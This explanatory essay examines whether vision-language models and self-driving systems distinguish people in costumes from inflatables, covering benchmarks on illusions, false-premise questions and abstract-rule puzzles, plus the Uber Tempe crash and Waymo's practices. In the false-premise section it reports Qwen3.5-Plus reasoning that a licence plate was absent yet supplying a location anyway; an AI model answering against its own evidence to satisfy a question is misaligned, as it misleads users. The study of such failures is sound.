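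Shane called this experiment "entirely unscientific", but she included a useful control. InstructBLIP gave the same range of answers about a normal baby giraffe, so its answers apparently depended very little on the coat in the picture. Knowledge of giraffes can't fully explain the answers either, since no giraffe has stripes. The model seems to have favoured whichever option came first. Both models are now long out of date, and the example mainly shows that a fluent description of a picture may contain little information from it.

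### Illusions that aren't illusions

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tests more systematically whether a model's answers come from the image itself or from memory of similar images. Ullman altered ten famous visual illusions to remove the illusion. In one of the originals, two circles of the same size appear to differ because of the circles around them; in his version, the two circles really do differ in size. He replaced the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. He also made simpler control pictures for most of the illusions.

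Ullman tested eight models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro Vision recognised the real illusions, but also treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. When he began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all of the altered pictures as illusions. The other five models did poorly throughout, so their answers are weak evidence about illusions in particular.

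These pictures serve the same purpose as the real cow in a costume test, which would show whether a model calls every cow on a city street a costume.

Ullman's test was small, and he scored the answers himself without collecting human responses to the same questions. The leading models also called some of the plain control pictures illusions. He had included those pictures to show that the models could judge lengths and brightness at all, so it is hard to tell how many of the other errors came from remembering a famous picture.

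### Asking what is and what appears

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked models two questions about each picture, for example which red circle *is* bigger and which *appears* bigger. In a similar test, Flavell asked children what a sponge really was and what it looked like. Each question about the pictures had three fixed answer options, so nobody had to interpret the responses.

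Their final set had 28 genuine illusions, 28 fake ones that were just as they appeared, and 56 control pictures without the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion. They also tested 52 people on a representative sample of the pictures and used the most common answer to each question as the human answer. The table shows how often both answers about a picture were right. For the models, the last two columns include only fake illusions whose genuine counterparts the model got fully right.

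| Observer | Genuine illusions | Fake illusions | Fake illusions with the surrounding shapes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 | 61% | 0% | 12% |
| People | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |

Judged only on the genuine illusions, GPT-4o seemed to distinguish appearance from reality better than people did. On the fake ones, both models usually gave the right answer about appearance and the wrong one about reality. When shown two circles of plainly different sizes, they would answer that one appeared bigger but that both were the same size. That answer is correct for the famous illusion, which suggests that the models had learned it from descriptions of that illusion.

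The control pictures support this explanation for GPT-4o, which did much better once the surrounding shapes were gone and the picture no longer resembled the famous one. Claude 3.5 did badly either way, so memory of particular illusions can't explain most of its mistakes. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that it may have had trouble with unusual abstract pictures, or tended to judge similar shapes to be equal. The instruction to judge the actual features "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you" may also have contributed by hinting that appearance and reality differ, although people read the same instructions and were not misled.

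A test that used only costumes would have the same weakness as the genuine illusions. A model could learn to answer "it looks like a dinosaur, but it's really a person" whenever someone asks about appearance and reality, and would then give the same answer about a tethered balloon.

### Extra legs

Models have strong expectations about ordinary things as well as famous illusions. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests these expectations with altered pictures of animals, shoe and car logos, flags, chess pieces and other familiar subjects. The models did poorly on six of its seven tasks. In an additional experiment, five models had to count the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They were right 2 per cent of the time on average, and 1 per cent of the time for the birds.

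A model that always answers "two" for birds and "four" for mammals would get every normal animal right and every altered one wrong. The results are close to that pattern, and the researchers conclude that the models mostly relied on memorised knowledge instead of inspecting the legs. Poor visual perception may have made this worse, since a bird's legs are thin and a model that can't make them out has little besides memorised knowledge to use. Stronger expectations and weaker visual evidence both make the usual answer more likely, so a low score doesn't show which of them caused the errors.

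An inflatable dinosaur suit often has an unusual number of visible legs too, or the wearer's feet where the dinosaur's should be. A model that describes a typical dinosaur instead of the one in the image could miss the best evidence that someone is inside.

### Questions that assume the answer

The wording of a question can also create a false expectation. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed in 1975 that people are more likely to report having seen an object if an earlier question took its existence for granted. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to test for a similar effect in chat models.

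The researchers used 258 everyday photographs. For each one, a model picked out an object that was clearly present and a similar-looking object that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The researchers asked ten models four questions about each photograph and averaged the results across the models. The examples in the table are for a photograph with a newspaper but no magazine or television.

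| Type of question | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the real object there? | Is there a newspaper? | 97% |
| Is the look-alike there? | Is there a magazine? | 78% |
| Where is an unrelated absent object? | Is the television in the upper or lower half? | 73% |
| Where is the absent look-alike? | Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | 44% |

To answer the last two questions correctly, a model had to reject the assumption that the object was there. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, did so for 75 per cent of the look-alikes, and the weakest, a small version of Gemma 3, for 2 per cent.

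Reasoning at length before answering lowered accuracy on the last question from 61 to 40 per cent across the five models that Wang and colleagues tested both ways, and from 75 to 37 per cent for Qwen3.5-Plus. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' mistakes on this question concerned objects that the same model had correctly identified as absent when asked directly. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus generated reasoning that correctly ruled out a licence plate in the picture but concluded that an answer was required anyway, and it then gave the position of a sign.

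That model gave the kind of answer the question called for and hadn't mistaken the sign for a licence plate. Many people would probably do the same if a friend asked where the magazine was and only a newspaper was lying there. Some of the responses were also hard to grade. Seed-2.0-Lite often corrected the question and then gave the position of the visible object, and its score on the last question was 69 per cent with one AI grader and 54 per cent with another. The average over all ten models barely changed between graders.

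Whether a model should point out that a dinosaur is a person in a costume depends on the question. If someone asks whether the dinosaur is to the left of the bus, "yes" is a sensible answer, because people call the figure a dinosaur even when they all know it is a costume. If someone asks what the dinosaur eats, a useful answer has to mention the person inside.

Other objects in the picture can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, used an image generator to add one to four objects to simple photographs without changing the main subject. Objects associated with a different category, such as a bird cage beside a vehicle, reduced accuracy most, while objects that suited the subject reduced it little or not at all. The models did better when prompted to concentrate on the main object's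 features. By analogy, a parade float behind a costumed person might make a model more likely to call the person a balloon.

### What a thing is made of and what it can do

Predicting what would happen to an object takes more than recognising it correctly. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Taxonomy*, tested whether models could work out an object's material, physical properties, function and affordances (the actions it makes possible), all of which also distinguish a balloon from a body.

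The benchmark has about 28,000 multiple-choice questions on 5,802 images, which are either photographs or computer-generated scenes. In the easiest questions about objects, the model picks the one that fits a description. In others, it might have to pick the object made of slate. The hardest questions require considering several properties at once. For example, an object that could serve as a temporary step stool has to be rigid, stable, flat on top and about the right height.

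| Model, on photographs | Matching a description | Matching a property | Combining properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 78% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 52% | 40% |

All three models did worse as the questions required more knowledge about the objects. On the computer-generated scenes, GPT-5 scored 52 per cent at matching descriptions and only 6 points lower at combining properties, so most of the difficulty there evidently came earlier, in recognising the objects or finding the right ones.

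Lee and colleagues also wrote 50 harder questions by hand. GPT-5 got 20 per cent of them right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 per cent. These scores rose to 30 and 34 per cent when the prompt included one worked example that reasoned from the scene to the objects and then to their properties. One example can't have taught the models much about materials, so they already had some relevant knowledge that they weren't using, though the example may have taught them what sort of answer the researchers wanted.

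Most objects in such a benchmark have the properties their appearance suggests, so a model can recognise a chalkboard and recall that chalkboards are made of slate. This method fails for the person in the inflatable dinosaur suit. Recalling the properties of dinosaurs gives the wrong answer, and recalling those of inflatables gives only half of the right one, because the model has to assign some properties to the suit and others to the wearer.

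### How to test costumes and inflatables directly

None of these researchers set out to test models on costumes or inflatables, but their methods suggest how to do it. A basic test would use four photographs taken on the same pavement, from the same position and in the same light.

| Photograph | Looks like a dinosaur? | Is there a person? | What happens if the fan's battery runs out? |
|---|---|---|---|
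| A person in an inflated dinosaur suit | yes | yes | The suit sags onto the wearer |
| The same suit, inflated on a stand with nobody inside | yes | no | The suit sags onto the stand |
| The same person with the suit packed away | no | yes | Nothing visible changes |
| A sealed dinosaur balloon of the same shape | yes | no | Nothing, because it has no fan |

The first two photographs have the same outline and material and differ only in whether a person is inside. The first and third both have a person inside and differ only in appearance. The second and fourth look alike and are both empty, but they hold their shape in different ways, so comparing them tests whether the model has learned anything about inflatables beyond their shine.

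A model should get credit for a pair only if it is right about both photographs. A model that always answers that someone is inside the dinosaur would get half of the photographs in the first pair right but none of the pairs. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would get a quarter of the pairs right. The empty suit is especially important because most inflated dinosaur suits in photographs probably have somebody in them.

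The photographs must contain enough evidence to answer the question. If shoes show below the occupied suit but not below the empty one, a model could pass by looking for shoes. Shoes are sensible evidence, but the test should also include an empty suit with shoes placed under it and an occupied suit with the wearer's face visible behind the plastic window. If people checking a photograph can't tell whether anyone is inside, the right answer is that the picture doesn't show it.

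The same design would also work for a cow suit and a live cow, and for a cat in a tapir costume, with separate questions about what each one is and what it depicts.

The follow-up questions need to have different correct answers for the two members of a pair. "Would a strong wind move it?" is a poor question because wind affects both suits. "Should somebody call an ambulance if a car hits it?" is better. So is asking how the figure could cross the road after its battery runs out. The wearer could climb out or keep walking in the limp suit, but someone would have to carry the empty suit.

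Two more controls would help locate the cause of a mistake. Asking the questions without a picture would measure what the model expects from the words alone. Replacing the picture with an accurate written description would show whether the model can answer once it has the relevant facts. If it answers correctly from the description but not from the photograph, it has probably failed to perceive something in the photograph and may still understand costumes.

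### Right answers from unintended rules

A model might pass such a test in an unexpected way. Mancoridis and colleagues found that language models could define a concept but then fail to apply it. A model can also apply the right label for a reason that has little to do with the concept.

The best evidence comes from puzzles with coloured grids. In each puzzle of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule behind the change, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a set of simpler puzzles about 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Early chat models did badly on it. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported a large gap between people and both the text and image versions of GPT-4.

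Two years later, the best models had caught up when they received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 ConceptARC test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to state its rule as well as draw the new grid. They then sorted the rules by hand into three groups. An *intended* rule used the idea behind the puzzle, an *unintended* rule fitted all the examples but used something else, and an *incorrect* rule didn't fit the examples.

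In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from a stack. Claude stated this rule, but Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the arbitrary number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule happened to fit the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In other cases, an unintended rule gave the right answer. For example, in a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by choosing the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle.

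The table covers runs in which the models could also write and run code. The last three columns break down only the correct grids.

| Solver and format | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended or incorrect rule | Rule missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| People, images | 73% | 74% | 7% | 19% |

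o3 was slightly more accurate than people. But more than a quarter of its correct grids came with a rule that missed the idea behind the puzzle, compared with 7 per cent for people, or 9 per cent excluding human rules that nobody could classify. People's rules also mentioned objects and shapes more often than the models' rules, which more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers.

This isn't quite a fair comparison, because the people saw coloured pictures and the models saw numbers. People who had to work from numbers might also have noticed patterns in them. Beger and colleagues accept this, and reply that they are disputing the inference that high scores on the text version show humanlike abstraction. That reply is sound as far as the scores go, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap is due to the format.

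The models were much less accurate with images. Without code, none of the three got more than 7 per cent of the grids right. With code, which allowed it to use image-processing tools, o3 reached 29 per cent. Yet it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the images, and Gemini did so for 24 per cent while getting only 6 per cent of the grids right. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. Grid accuracy alone would therefore greatly understate how often Gemini found the rule.

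### Are the stated rules the ones the models used?

A model might solve a puzzle one way and then describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid the model produced. It did in more than 90 per cent of the cases they could judge. For o3 the figure was about 98 per cent.

When a model's stated rule and its grid are both correct, a match between them is weak evidence that the model used the rule, because it could have found the answer first and then invented a rule that fits. A match is better evidence when the grid is incorrect. If Gemini states an odd rule about colour numbers and then makes the mistake that rule would produce, it probably used the rule or something equivalent to it.

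The rules also varied between attempts, so o3 cannot be said to have one fixed rule for a given puzzle. When the researchers ran part of the test three times, each model's rule stayed in the same category for only about 55 per cent of the puzzles, although the overall share of rules in each category was stable. Sorting the rules into categories involved judgement, and pairs of researchers working independently agreed on 85 per cent of a sample.

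Changing the puzzle is a more direct check than asking the model about it. Renumbering the colours should change the answer of a model that relies on colour numbers, but not of one that looks for the top and bottom objects. More test grids for each puzzle also help, because an accidental pattern is less likely to hold in all of them.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 ideas, and used it to make 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

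If its successes had been spread evenly and independently over the grids, it would have got all ten right in only about 1 per cent of puzzles (0.63¹⁰). The actual figure is much higher, so the model seems to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles, but for many others it seems to have found an unreliable rule or applied its rule unreliably. The puzzles were solvable, since for 69 per cent of them at least one model could answer each of the ten grids. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights, and the leading commercial models may well do better.

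They also measured how often Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations of two puzzles that shared a feature were closer together than those of two puzzles that didn't. Chance would give 50 per cent. For puzzles that shared an action, such as recolouring or moving an object, the figure peaked at 73 per cent. At the same point in the network, it was 65 per cent for puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's concepts. The model therefore had some general representation of what to do to the objects, even across puzzles that looked quite different. The researchers haven't shown that it uses this representation to find its answers.

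With three examples per puzzle, a much smaller network trained from scratch on these puzzles got all ten grids right in 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58 per cent, far more than any of the large models managed with three. Additional examples rule out many of the accidental patterns that fit a small set.

The costume photographs could be used in the same way. After a model says that there is a person in the dinosaur suit, a researcher can ask what in the picture shows this, and then change the picture to test the answer. If the model mentions the face behind the window, the next photograph should show the suit with an empty window. If it says that dinosaurs are extinct, the next one should show the empty suit on its stand, where that reason is still true even though nobody is inside.

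## How self-driving cars handle people in costumes

A self-driving car only has to avoid hitting a person in a dinosaur suit, which may not require any concept of a costume. A multimodal chat model, by contrast, can show that it recognises the person in the suit by answering questions about them.

### Halloween data

In October 2015, Google asked employees' children to hang around its parked self-driving cars in their Halloween costumes. This gave the sensors and software extra practice at recognising children, according to *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015), a post by the Google project that became Waymo. IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015) reports that one child wore spray-painted cardboard boxes and that another costume looked like a papier-mâché Jupiter with legs.

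A Google spokesman told IndustryWeek that the system sorted objects into four classes: pedestrian, cycle, vehicle and other. It predicted what an object would do from its class, speed, direction and erratic movement. The system should classify a child in a tall pointed hat as a pedestrian, not a go-cart with an antenna, based on the child's movement and basic shape. None of the classes describes a costume, so a correct label can't show that the system distinguished a costumed child from any other child.

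Korosec (2015) reported in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* that Google also programmed its cars to drive more cautiously around all children. Autoblog's *Halloween provides teachable moments for self-driving cars* (2015) points out that costumes can change how children move, which made the data more useful. But the cars were parked, so the exercise didn't test how they would drive. None of these accounts gives the share of costumed children that the system recognised.

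In 2019, Waymo published footage from Arizona of people in inflatable dinosaur suits. It said that when its cars encounter something like a group of dinosaurs dancing on a corner, "our system recognizes there is something strange going on" and the car proceeds more cautiously. This is rare direct evidence about inflatable costumes, but it comes from a company describing its own product and includes no error rates. Waymo also didn't say whether the system had classed the dancers as pedestrians. A detector of unusual things could make the car equally cautious without representing that there were people inside the suits.

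There was little independent research to compare this with. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) still described detecting pedestrians of diverse appearance as a crucial challenge that was "not widely discussed".

### What the other sensors add

A single camera image doesn't directly give distance. A two-metre dinosaur suit 20 metres away fills as much of the picture as a one-metre plush dinosaur 10 metres away. Lidar, a sensor that sends out pulses of laser light and times their reflections, can tell them apart:

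distance = speed of light × time for the round trip / 2

A lidar pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has reflected off a surface 30 metres away. Many such measurements give the surface's size and three-dimensional shape. Radar works similarly, using radio waves. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the geometry, cameras supply the colours and written signs, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust.

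Lidar mostly measures the outside of the suit, so the 3D shape it records is still a dinosaur's. Size, movement and contact with the ground are better evidence of whether a person is inside. A person moves forward in steps, usually with at least one foot on the road, while a tethered balloon sways around a fixed point and may hang in the air. The suit can obscure this evidence too, by hiding the wearer's legs or making the wearer waddle.

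Tracking an object over time lets a system predict its path without knowing what it is:

velocity = (position now − earlier position) / time between them

predicted position = position now + velocity × time ahead

Suppose a figure is 7 metres to the left of the car's path and was 8.4 metres from the path a second ago. It is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in five seconds if it keeps going. A balloon on a one-metre tether can't reach it, and the balloon's average velocity over several seconds is close to zero.

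### Caution without recognition

A car can also be safe around things that its system fails to identify. Let *p* be the probability that an unidentified object is a person, *C* the cost of hitting a person and *D* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the estimated chance that an object is a person is above about 0.01 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with similar ones the car would stop for someone in a dinosaur suit even if its system estimated only a 1 per cent chance that the object was a person.

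The same rule would stop the car for a dinosaur balloon that the wind had blown low over the road, and the car might not move until the balloon did. Needless stops are a nuisance, and frequent hard braking can cause rear-end crashes, so developers have a reason to limit their cars' caution.

### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She wasn't in costume, but the crash shows what can happen when a system detects a person early but never classifies her consistently.

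The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's decisions from its recorded data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
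| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it couldn't calculate that she was steadily crossing the road. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the system combined that history with the usual goal of the class to predict that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, treated them as static, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, so it wasn't cautious about things it couldn't identify.

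Labelling her a pedestrian might have helped, because the system could use the observed speed of something it had continuously labelled a pedestrian to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk. It never gave her that label, and the NTSB attributes this to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers.

Uber had made matters worse by designing the system to hold back braking for one second in an emergency, so that it wouldn't make extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. When it ended, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision.

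The system was allowed to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and to increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car, travelling at about 20 metres per second, needed roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 2.1 seconds. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the system expected a bicycle to stay in the next lane. If it had predicted correctly then and braked immediately, the car could still have stopped in time.

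The changing labels were only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

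After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. This would also help with costumes. A system might alternate between labeling a person in a dinosaur suit "pedestrian" and "other", but with the history intact it could still predict where the person was going.

### A stop sign on a T-shirt

A self-driving car can also react to a picture of an object. In videos that circulated in 2024, Arizona content creator Jason Carr wore a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped. Carscoops reports that he first came out from behind parked cars, so commenters objected that the car might have stopped for a person stepping into the road. Carr then tried again from the pavement, and the cars stopped in three of four tests, according to CarExpert. They stopped less consistently at night, perhaps because the shirt reflects less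 light than a real sign.

*Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, states that the system mistook the shirt for a real traffic signal. The tests don't establish this. None of the reports mentions a trial with a plain T-shirt in the same place, which would show whether the cars were stopping for the sign or for the man.

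Carr suggested that the system might have confused him with a construction worker holding a sign. This is plausible, because a Waymo statement in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo car froze briefly during trip near Downtown Phoenix* lists that situation among those the company prepares its cars for. Waymo's cars use detailed maps, but they can't ignore a sign just because it isn't on the map. Waymo gives a temporary stop sign as an example of something new that a car has to deal with as it drives.

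The printed sign and the worker's sign may look much the same from the road. The worker's sign is real because someone uses it to direct traffic. People also judge other artefacts largely by what they are for. A system that stopped for any red octagon with the word "STOP" on it would be using a shortcut, like those image classifiers learn. Further tests could put the shirt on a hanger, or have Carr hold up a real sign.

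### Multimodal models and rare scenes

Waymo now uses a multimodal model to interpret scenes like these. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a two-part system. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other, trained using Google's Gemini, works from camera images and is meant to help with rare situations. If a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, for example, the first part may detect room to pass, while the second can prompt the car to take another route.

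By August 2026, Waymo was calling the output of such models "hints". It said the models were good at high-level reasoning but were too slow for real-time control and lacked sufficient spatial awareness on their own. A hint that the dinosaur is a person could be useful. But in chat models expectations can outweigh the image, so the hints may be less reliable in the unusual scenes where a car needs them.

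Neither post measures how much the multimodal model helps. The 2025 post reports more than a ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure covers the whole service, mostly on ordinary roads. Waymo also has a commercial interest in these claims. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the safety standards the company favours would reward its head start over rivals.

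In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator that generates both camera images and lidar data, and its example scenes include "A pedestrian dressing up as a T-rex" (Waymo, 2026). The company did not report how its driving system responded. Because a model generates the simulated lidar data too, engineers would need to check it against measurements of a real suit.

Being able to simulate a rare scene evidently doesn't guarantee that the cars can handle it. The same set of examples includes a flooded street, but Il Messaggero's *Robotaxi, Waymo sospende i servizi in autostrada negli Usa per rischio incidenti* reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis after an incident in San Antonio that April, and later stopped its service in Atlanta after cars got stuck on flooded roads.

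Published benchmark results cover research models rather than Waymo's service. *Waymo's EMMA* (Hwang, 2025) describes a driving model adapted from Gemini and its results on datasets including nuScenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that a program can do well on nuScenes by extrapolating the car's past movement, without using the camera images.

Xu and colleagues therefore built a harder benchmark from 4,021 driving segments showing situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of ordinary driving. A model uses camera images, a rough direction and the car's recent motion to plan the next five seconds. Human raters have scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. A plan close enough to one of these gets its rating, and a plan further away gets

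score = rating × 0.1^(*r* − 1)

where *r* is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed. If a path has a rating of 10, a plan 20 per cent beyond the allowed distance scores 6.3. The final score for a scene can't fall below 4.

Of the submissions that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, Poutine scored highest, at 7.99. It uses a multimodal language model. Two others with such models scored 7.74 and 7.56, while UniPlan, which uses a diffusion model, scored 7.78. Their training data also differed, so these scores don't isolate what a language model adds. Poutine's score was still competitive after more than a year of further work. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) includes methods that scored 7.84 and 7.856 in its list of the ten best published methods.

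These scores measure only whether a planned path is sensible, so a model that steers well clear of a person in a dinosaur suit gets full marks whether it represents the figure as a person, a dinosaur or a large obstacle. The raters normally deducted two points for a safety violation but only one for unnecessary braking, such as stopping for a balloon.

### Telling a concept from caution

When a self-driving car safely passes a person in a dinosaur suit, that is good evidence that it detected something and gave it enough room. It doesn't strongly suggest that the system grasps what a costume is, because a rule of slowing down for anything unfamiliar would produce the same behaviour. Unsafe driving is also hard to interpret, because the fault may lie outside recognition. Even if Uber's system had correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, its design would still have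 held back the brakes.

Researchers could test whether a self-driving system distinguishes a costumed person from an inflatable object by comparing its responses, on a closed track, to a remotely controlled dummy in an inflated suit and a tethered balloon of the same size and shape. They would need to record the system's labels, its predicted paths for the dummy and balloon, and the car's speed. Equal caution around both would suggest a general response to strange objects. If the system predicted that the dummy might cross the road and that the balloon would stay near its anchor, it would be distinguishing them in a way that matters for driving.

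Even then, it might be relying only on the dummy's movement. A harder test would keep the dummy still at the kerb, with its shoes visible under the suit, and move the balloon's anchor slowly towards the road.
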